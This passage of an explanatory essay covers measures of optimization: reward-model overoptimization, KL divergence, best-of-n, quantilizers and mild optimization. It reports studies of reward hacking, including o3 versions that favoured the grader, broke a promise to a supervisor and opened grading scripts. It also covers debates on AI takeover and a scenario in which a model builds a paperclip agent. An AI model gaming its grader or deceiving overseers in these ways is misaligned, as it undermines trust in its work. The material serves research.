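Random errors in the proxy can explain why the gold score rises slowly, but not why it later falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. Then the gold score keeps rising, on average half as fast as the proxy score, however far optimization goes. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

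The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d, so the whole gain disappears at twice the peak's distance, or four times its KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Someone using best-of-n would rarely see much of the decline, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak were at 6 nats, reaching it would take about 1,100 samples, but the gain would not disappear until 24 nats, which would take about 72 billion samples.

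The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples (6 nats), then tested its predictions on up to 60,000 samples (10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of optimization, where it implies infinitely steep improvement.

As the proxy grew, the peak gold score rose and β declined smoothly. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues concluded that the larger model hadn't applied more optimization power to the proxy. They tested only two sizes, but the result suggests that a model's size shouldn't be used as a measure of how hard it optimizes.

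### Why equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the true score and to damage it. Gao and colleagues concluded, for two reasons, that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

The first is that KL divergence also counts irrelevant changes, as it did with the lamp and the coins. If training made a chatbot open every answer with the same greeting instead of picking from 1,000 equally likely ones, that change alone would add 6.9 nats of divergence. Best-of-n would need about 2,700 samples to produce that much divergence.

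The second reason is that a tiny change can matter a great deal if it affects an important behavior. If the chance that a chatbot reveals a password rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than half the divergence from generating two answers and keeping the better one.

The training of a legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) may be an example of this. The model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, while the recorded divergence rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007. By the end of training, the model had lost 43 percentage points on a larger test. However, training software often reports divergence per token (a word or part of a word). If these figures are per token, the divergence over a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats, which isn't tiny. Divergence figures from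 different papers can't be compared until someone has checked whether each is per token.

Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score was a better basis for comparison. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in gold score, but it later reached a higher peak.

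The proxy score is also a limited measure of optimization. It can compare only methods that use the same proxy, because another reward model has a different scale and different errors. Even with one proxy, the true values can be very different when the scores are equal, as they were at the railway junction. When a reader asked why the study had used KL divergence, leogao replied that it was mostly because earlier work had.

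### Three scores for best-of-1,024

Measures can disagree even about a single use of best-of-n. The usual formula for its KL divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. For n = 1,024 this gives 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits.

The formula is closely related to the improbability measure. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives it by converting each answer's reward into a number that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. This number is the answer's improbability score in nats. Best-of-n keeps the largest of n such numbers, and the formula gives the divergence between the distribution of the largest number and the distribution of a single one.

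The largest of n improbability scores averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats. For n = 1,024, that is 7.5 nats, or 10.8 bits, compared with a KL divergence of 8.6 bits. Subtracting the 1.4 bits that a single random answer scores on average leaves 9.4 bits, which still doesn't match the KL divergence.

If rewards follow a bell curve, the least-disturbance measure gives a third figure of 5.3 nats, or 7.6 bits. The best of 1,024 answers is then on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, and 5.3 nats is the smallest divergence that could raise the average reward by that much.

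For large n, the expected improbability score is about 2.3 bits above the KL divergence, so anyone who used only best-of-n could convert one into the other. The conversion doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which can increase the divergence without improving the answers.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula for KL divergence under best-of-n sampling gives only an upper bound. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the reward model scores yes higher. The divergence can't exceed 1 bit however many samples we draw, because selection can at most make yes certain. The formula gives 8.6 bits for 1,024 samples and rises without limit as we draw more.

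The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the n samples. This is usually true for long answers but not for one-word answers. Gao and colleagues calculated their divergences from the formula, so the values on their horizontal axis may be too high for prompts with short answers.

### Where the square root comes from

In many experiments, the proxy reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and so does the true reward at first. There is a simpler explanation for this shared pattern than that all the experiments measured the same underlying quantity.

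Suppose the original model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let K be the KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a short proof, which starts from a standard inequality that holds for any positive number t:

gain in average reward ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain in average reward ≤ σ√(2K)

If rewards follow a bell curve, it takes at least half a nat to raise the average reward by one standard deviation, 2 nats to raise it by two, and 4.5 nats to raise it by three. Each further step takes more nats than the last because higher rewards are increasingly rare.

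Mroueh shows that the same limit holds for any algorithm, provided the tails of the reward distribution are no heavier than a bell curve's. Heavier tails might allow faster gains, so the square root reflects how the original model's rewards are spread out. KL divergence sets an upper limit on how much a method could have gained, and an inefficient method may gain far less.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

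Some newer methods train a chatbot without a separate reward model, using people's comparisons directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on models that summarized Reddit posts. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against ones written by people.

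Even without a reward model, win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the researchers allowed the model to move far from its starting point, it often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports a hump-shaped curve but doesn't show which formula is right. It also produced no proxy score from a separate reward model that could replace KL divergence in comparisons.

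The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest deteriorated much less, and hardly at all with one of the three methods. This seems to conflict with the 2022 finding that a language model's size made little difference. The results may differ because in direct training the chatbot also serves as its own reward model, so making it larger improves the proxy too.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarizes the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues as showing that the gap between proxy and true reward grows with "optimization strength". This is true within each method, but the phrase suggests a common scale across methods, which they did not find.

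The amount of preference data also affects how much optimization is useful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then drew up to 8,192 answers for each test prompt. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows with

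√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Once K is the larger, more optimization brings no further true gain and may do harm. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%.

The best gold score for each proxy followed this pattern closely, both for best-of-n and for the exponential weighting used in the railway junction example. With the smallest proxy, though, a logarithm fitted the results about as well as the square root of a logarithm.

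This is the best evidence so far that one law can cover two methods. But the two methods are similar, since both choose among answers the original model has already written. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights and for which KL divergence worked poorly as a measure in 2022.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues had predicted the benefit of doing this. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds with a fresh reward model each time, their formula becomes

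R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Dividing the same total distance into more rounds then produces a better result. Going from one round to three should help as much as going from three to nine. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and the researchers expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that overoptimization declined from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. The result depends on both how far the model moves and how often the developers correct the target.

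### How much of the gain is real

Researchers still use KL divergence routinely. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, that they watch it closely during training, partly because a very large value can be a sign of a bug. It doesn't need to be comparable between methods for that purpose.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, add a measure of how much optimization goes to waste. They put proxy and gold rewards on the same scale by expressing both in standard deviations of the rewards of a common set of answers. They then calculate

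capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

If the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward rises by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the apparent gain isn't real. An index above 1 means that true quality has fallen.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps of reinforcement learning. In one run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Across four pairings of chatbot and reward model, between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain wasn't real. But the gold reward mostly leveled off, whereas it had fallen in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to their penalty on KL divergence during training, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold reward fell slightly.

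The same amount of optimization can be much more wasteful with a poor proxy than with a good one. For best-of-64, the average index was 0.42 with proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 with proxies trained on 80,000. Both cases used 64 samples, so the usual formula gives the same KL divergence for each.

The kind of damage depended on the proxy too. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and chatbots trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Another rewarded displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Chatbots trained on that one invented much less, but they failed to answer 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions. Knowing how much a model was optimized doesn't let us predict which of these faults it will have.

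Reinforcement learning also produced tricks that best-of-n did not. In one pairing of chatbot and reward model, formatting such as lists accounted for 35% of reinforcement learning's unreal gain by the end of training, but none of best-of-n's. Best-of-n can only pick from what the original model already writes, while reinforcement learning can make a rare habit common and then build on it.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods at an equal divergence of 4 nats. They tested whether a chatbot exploits a reward model more easily when both come from the same family of models, and found no clear sign that it does under reinforcement learning. Their calculation compares pairings of chatbot and reward model within each method before comparing the methods, so it depends less on whether 4 nats represents the same amount of optimization in both.

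### When training changes what the model pursues

All these experiments treat the target as fixed and measure how far a model moves toward it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in the target itself. They compared four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to see how much each version's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its work. The versions were saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

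A model that acts to please the grader behaves the same as one that acts to help the user, as long as the grader rewards helpful work. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain coding style while users prefer the opposite style, and the other learned the reverse. If the grader's supposed preference influences a model's code more than the users' does, each copy will lean toward the style it learned that the grader rewards. The researchers call the difference between the two copies the gap. They repeated the procedure with the company's leadership and with a fictional European law in place of users.

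Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest version to the latest. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents, since that should have widened every gap. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

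The difference was larger in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Before seeing any documents, the late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time, so the large effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

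Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. One was an open-weight model that another organization had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The method did less well on a model trained to please users. That model still slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

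The o3 result comes from a single training run, and it doesn't show how much of the change came from the amount of training and how much from the kinds of tasks. But it shows that two versions of a model can differ in what they pursue as well as in how effectively they pursue it. A curve of reward against KL divergence doesn't separate these two kinds of change.

Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold once models could actively manipulate the proxy, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do. Both the early and the late o3 versions sometimes searched for the grading script or opened it, in up to a third of attempts on some tests. A model that has read the script can target the grader's mistakes even without tampering with the script, whereas best-of-n finds those mistakes only by chance.

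## Do proposals to optimize less need a number for how much?

Proposals to optimize less, known as mild optimization, each need a number to set the limit, but they limit different things. Some limit how far a system may move from behavior that people already trust, while others limit how high a proxy score it aims for or how long it trains. None of these numbers is a general measure of optimization power. Choosing a good one usually requires knowing how reliable the proxy is or how safe the trusted behavior is.

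### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

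The design comes with a limit on expected harm, which has a short proof. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and P(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q leaves a total probability of q, so the quantilizer multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q to make them sum to one. No action's probability can rise by more than that:

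P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times as large. If the person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. The proof works for any c, so nobody has to know which actions are harmful.

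Taylor also showed that no other method with this guarantee gets a higher expected proxy score. The guarantee has to hold even if all the harm comes from a single action, so no action's probability may rise to more than 1/q times its original value. A quantilizer gets the highest score within that limit by raising the top-ranked actions to it and dropping the rest. Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, which is 100 times, since an answer can be chosen only if it is among the 100 drawn. But the answer it chooses is on average at the 99th percentile of the proxy, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer.

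*Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, suggests setting q according to how much risk one will tolerate. If we accept a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, and a random action from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, q can be as low as 0.01. If the trusted distribution's chance is instead one in 20,000, q can't be below 0.5. The right q therefore depends on the trusted distribution as well as on how much risk we accept.

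### Equal divergence without equal safety

Each action a quantilizer might take is 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer's KL divergence from that distribution is log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.01, that is about 6.6 bits.

A change of the same 6.6 bits can be much more dangerous. Suppose the trusted distribution gives some event a one-in-40,000 chance, and an agent raises it to one in two. The average is still 6.6 bits, because half the time the event happens, with its probability multiplied by 20,000 (14.3 bits), and half the time something else happens, with its probability halved (−1 bit). An agent with a KL limit of 6.6 bits would do this if its proxy gave the event a high score and everything else the same low one. The quantilizer could raise the event's chance to no more than one in 400.

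Limiting q also limits KL divergence, but limiting KL divergence doesn't limit how much more likely a disaster becomes. As with the chatbot that might reveal a password, the probability of one outcome can increase enormously while the divergence stays modest.

### KL penalties and heavy tails

When developers train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, they usually subtract from the proxy reward a penalty equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence from the original model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that whether this penalty protects against errors in the proxy depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with stock market returns, and light-tailed otherwise, as with a bell curve.

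If the original model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, another model can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. Suppose every answer scores at least 1 and the chance of scoring above t is 1/t², which makes the average 2. Here are two ways to raise it to about 22:

- Make scores above 1,000 happen once in a hundred answers instead of once in a million. This takes 0.08 nats.
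- Make scores above a million happen once in 100,000 answers instead of once in a trillion. This takes 0.00015 nats.

If the extreme scores are errors, neither change makes the answers noticeably better. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means only that the new model is no better than the original. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can't produce either change. It would pick from answers scoring above 10, and its average score would be 20.

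The theorem shows that such models exist for any KL limit, however strict, but not that training would find them. However, Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty toward zero raises expected quality without limit if true quality has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. So a developer needs to know something about the errors to tell whether a looser KL penalty would help or hurt.

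The researchers tested which case applies in practice by having two open reward models score 30,000 strings of random tokens. One of the models also scored 16,000 chatbot-written texts. The scores mostly resembled bell curves, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings with unusually high scores. If a model produced the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time, it would diverge from the original chatbot by 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the errors of these reward models are light-tailed, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

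Independent errors of this kind can't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on quality.

They give an example of how this can matter even when the proxy is right on average. True quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the mean, but has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The very highest scores then almost all come from middling answers with large positive errors. If we accept only answers above some score and keep raising that score, the average quality of the accepted answers approaches 1 instead of growing indefinitely. The paper incorrectly gives this limit as 0.

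### Other distances

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends replacing KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of new to old probabilities, not its logarithm, and subtracts 1, so very large increases in probability count for much more than under KL. The table compares the quantilizer with the agent that raised a one-in-40,000 event to an even chance.

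| Measure of change | Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | Rare event raised to an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| χ² divergence | 99 | 9,999 |
| Largest increase in any probability | 100 times | 20,000 times |

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that the policies choose in each situation, but a small change in actions can add up to a large change in the situations an agent reaches. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the original one led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

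Their theorem assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the original policy. It applies to any new policy that does only things the original policy sometimes does. If we measure both gains in standard deviations of the rewards under the original policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. If the χ² divergence is 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 4, the lower limit is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward might fall.

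Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, for example, the true goal was to shorten commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Without a penalty, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

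| Environment | Original policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
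| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Most of the improvement in glucose control came from comparing situations as well as actions. A KL penalty that did this scored −48.9, nearly as good as the χ² penalty. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on situations alone gave the best result, −10.24. For the chatbot, the advantage from χ² was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. So these experiments support measuring change over situations more strongly than they support using χ².

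The results also depend on how Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength. They tried many strengths and reported the one with the best true reward in each case. Developers usually can't do this, because they wouldn't need a proxy if they could measure the true reward. The theorem suggests a strength based on r, but estimating r also requires some information about the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They propose training the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of all the reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy. This also gives a sharper guarantee. In the example with r = 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.5.

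In tests on the same five environments, Liu and colleagues' policies did better in the worst case than those trained with the earlier method. They still had to choose r, and they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to do it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. This avoids using the true reward, but a worst case calculated for r = 0.9 is not very informative if the real correlation is 0.3.

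Even with the right r, the divergence is hard to measure. Both methods train a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy reaches each situation than the original policy does. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained this network too little, so its policies still did things that the original policy never did. Training the network more thoroughly made the same penalty work better.

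### A setting that exists but that nobody can name

Goldilocks' Law, from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, is a theorem that some amount of optimization for an imperfect proxy does better than none. It starts from the best policies a designer could choose without knowing anything about the environment or people's preferences. The agent then picks policies that maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from a random choice among the starting policies)

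The parameter λ is the "optimization pressure", equal to 1/β in the usual form of the KL penalty. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the starting policies can turn out better than others. Under these assumptions, for any positive amount of information about people's preferences, some proxy containing no more than that amount gives a better expected result than the starting policies at some λ above zero.

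To prove this, the paper builds a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small fraction η and adding independent noise. It then calculates how fast the expected true reward changes as λ rises from zero. The rate is η times the average variance in true reward among the starting policies, which is positive, so the expected true reward must rise at first.

The proof doesn't establish how far the expected reward rises or for how long. Suppose there are two starting policies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and η is 0.01. The variance is 0.25, so the initial rate of improvement is 0.0025. With λ = 0.1, the expected reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.50025, which is enough to satisfy the theorem.

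A designer also can't build a proxy by this recipe, since it starts from the true reward. The errors of a real proxy may not be independent noise, in which case even the first small step might do harm. Because the unit of reward is arbitrary, a λ that works for one proxy can't be used with another without adjustment.

### Satisficing and early stopping

A satisficer accepts any action whose proxy score reaches some threshold. The threshold alone doesn't make it safe, because the action that maximizes the proxy also passes. If the satisficer picks at random from the acceptable actions in a trusted distribution, it is a quantilizer whose q, the fraction of actions that pass, depends on the task. Its expected harm can be up to 100 times that of the trusted distribution if one action in a hundred passes, and up to a million times if one in a million does.

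A higher threshold can also make the result less useful. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and half are bad. The proxy scores 99% of answers correctly and gives the other 1% huge random scores. Picking at random from the top half yields a good answer 99% of the time. Picking from the top 1% yields a good answer only half the time, because every answer there has a random score. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with independent heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold brings average quality back to that of the original distribution.

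*Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* discusses one remedy, which is to skip the very top of the ranking as well. In the example, skipping the top 1% and picking from the next 49% would always yield a good answer. But this requires knowing how many answers the proxy misjudges, and one commenter warns that the best cutoff can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the proxy's errors.

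Early stopping limits the amount of training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats it as another way of restricting how much an agent learns about its environment. Training steps are easy to count, but the best stopping point depends on the proxy and the training method.

### Objections to mild optimization

The trusted distribution may not be safe. A quantilizer's guarantee is only relative to that distribution, so if people cause a disaster once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause one every ten attempts. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. If the large benefits and harms of what people do roughly cancel out, multiplying the harms by 100 is a serious problem, and nothing guarantees that the benefits will rise too.

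Repeated decisions make this worse. Suppose a quantilizer makes ten separate decisions, each with q = 0.01, and a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row. That sequence can become 100¹⁰ times as likely. Choosing a whole plan at once with a single q restores the limit of 100, but the 6.6 bits then have to cover all ten decisions, so the agent can improve on ordinary behavior much less at each step.

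Another objection is that a limited agent might build an unlimited one. A satisficer has no reason to avoid this, since handing the task to a maximizer is a good way to reach its threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would be unlikely to do this if the trusted distribution makes it very unlikely. If people would build a maximizer once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000. The reply is weaker when the trusted distribution consists of what AI developers do, because building powerful optimizers may be an ordinary part of their work.

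Mild optimization also makes a system less useful, and for quantilizers we can calculate how much. The limit on how much more likely an action can become applies to good and bad actions alike. If a person would find a working plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find one at most once in 10 million. To give the quantilizer an even chance of finding one, we would have to set q to two in a billion, and then the expected harm could be 500 million times that of the trusted distribution. This may be acceptable for stacking blocks, where the trusted distribution does almost no harm, but it would be hard to justify for running a power grid.

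Taylor's partial answer is to limit the quantilizer's impact only in a chosen domain, so that it can still have large effects elsewhere. Someone then has to decide which effects to limit. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

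## Does danger depend on how much a system optimizes or on how it does it?

Limiting how much a system optimizes helps most if the danger comes mainly from the amount. Some writers on AI risk think it does. In their view, anything able to reach difficult enough goals is dangerous, whatever goes on inside it. Others think two systems can be equally good at reaching a goal but not equally dangerous, because they reach it in different ways. Experiments support the second view for at least one difference between systems, how far ahead training rewards them for planning. But part of the dispute is about which situations to count when measuring the amount.

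### The case for amount

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed AI risk in an online chat that MIRI had set up. Ngo thought that an AI that solves intellectual problems seemed less dangerous than one that achieves outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, and that solving some intellectual problems takes a powerful mind thinking about subjects in which dangerous strategies are easy to find. Ngo then suggested that developers might build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it.

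Yudkowsky doubted this, and compared it to trying to build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. A system that drives red cars well can also drive blue cars, even if it has never driven one, because the tasks have so much in common. Similarly, he expected an AI with sufficiently superhuman ability at almost any profitable task to be close to having the abilities needed to take over the world. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarized the argument in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) as saying that an AI that decides humanity's future must produce high-impact plans, and that such plans are "consequentialist".

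Ngo answered that people tend to lump abilities together when they don't know how those abilities work. He said an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might reason very well but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it had never needed a long-term memory. Yudkowsky recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens but could handle about 4,000, so a limit during training may not hold later. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* also pointed out that AI had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need.

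Ngo suggested that good science requires much less influence on the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of influence matters less than the abilities needed to have any at all. He said that asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a hundred million.

He also expected the first really dangerous AI to have a setting that could be turned up to make it more dangerous. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, can search further ahead with more computing power, but GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had no such setting. Reasoning models such as o3 have since added something similar, since they can spend more computation on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning before they answer.

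*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, makes a purer argument that danger depends on how much a system optimizes. Veedrac imagines a text-prediction model with no goals of its own, no memory between answers, and the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

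If the user runs this program, it may crash or place some unwanted orders. But one of the many calls to the model might produce code that coordinates the others. After enough improvements of this kind, the programs together amount to an agent that pursues paperclips without limit. The model produced the program because it was a good answer to the question, not because anyone designed the model to build agents or because it had a hidden goal of building one. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, which makes dangerous plans achievable, and that agents are only the most effective way to carry them out.

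The story works only if the model gives a much better answer than those it learned from. Veedrac acknowledges that nothing in training selected for answers that good. Whether a text predictor would produce such an answer depends on how it generalizes beyond its training data, which may differ between kinds of system.

A high score isn't sufficient for danger either. Suppose a system measures a metal rod to within a billionth of its length, which a random guess would do about one time in a billion. The measurement scores about 30 bits, but the result is a harmless number. The argument that danger depends on the amount of optimization therefore has to be limited to systems whose goals give them some reason to affect the wider world.

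### Direct and amortized optimizers

The AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of choosing an action. A direct optimizer searches for a good action each time it must act, while an amortized optimizer applies a policy learned from earlier solutions. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Learning the policy takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over many later uses, each of which takes little.

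In a situation x, a direct optimizer calculates

action = argmax over a of U(a, x)

where U is its objective and argmax picks out the action with the highest value. For an amortized optimizer, developers start with many situations x, each paired with a good action a\*. Training then adjusts the weights φ of a neural network f to bring its answers as close as possible to the good ones:

φ\* = argmin over φ of E[ L(a\*, f(x; φ)) ]

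Here L measures how wrong an answer is, and E is the average over the examples. After training, the system responds to a new situation x by calculating f(x; φ\*). The objective U doesn't appear in this calculation, so it affects behavior only through the examples.

*Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's idea, describes how direct and amortized optimizers should differ as computing power grows. A direct optimizer gets closer to the best possible action for its objective, and that action may be nothing like what it did before, while an amortized optimizer gets closer to the best description of its training data. If the data contain very few dangerous actions, more computing power should make an amortized optimizer safer, as long as it doesn't generalize badly to unfamiliar situations.

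A chess program that searches for moves needs only the rules and enough time, but each further move it looks ahead multiplies the work by about 30, the number of legal moves in each position. Looking two moves ahead means considering 900 sequences, and looking six moves ahead means considering 729 million. A network that has learned to pick moves does the same amount of work in every position, but it first has to learn from millions of games.

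Readers of the summary replied that many systems do both. MuZero searches using learned networks. AlphaGo used learned networks to reduce the number of moves it had to search, and developers can use the results of a search as new training examples. People act out of habit most of the time but can plan when they need to. The summary itself treats the two types as ends of a spectrum.

One reader pointed out that a network could learn a search procedure from data, though whether trained networks do search internally is a separate question. Such a network would be a learned optimizer, and we couldn't rely on it to stay close to its training data just because an amortized method produced it. Another reader thought amortization was just one tool for steering toward outcomes, which is roughly the view of someone who thinks the amount of optimization matters most.

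### Two robots with the same score

Suppose two hospital robots each have to pass ten junctions, turning left or right at each, and only one of the 1,024 possible routes leads to the pharmacy. One robot has a map and searches it for the fastest route. The other has learned the turns from recordings of hospital porters and repeats them. Both reach the pharmacy. A robot turning at random would get there once in 1,024 attempts on average, so both score 10 bits on the improbability measure.

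Now suppose the building changes, and somebody updates the first robot's map but doesn't retrain the second robot.

| Change | Robot that searches | Robot that learned the turns |
|---|---|---|
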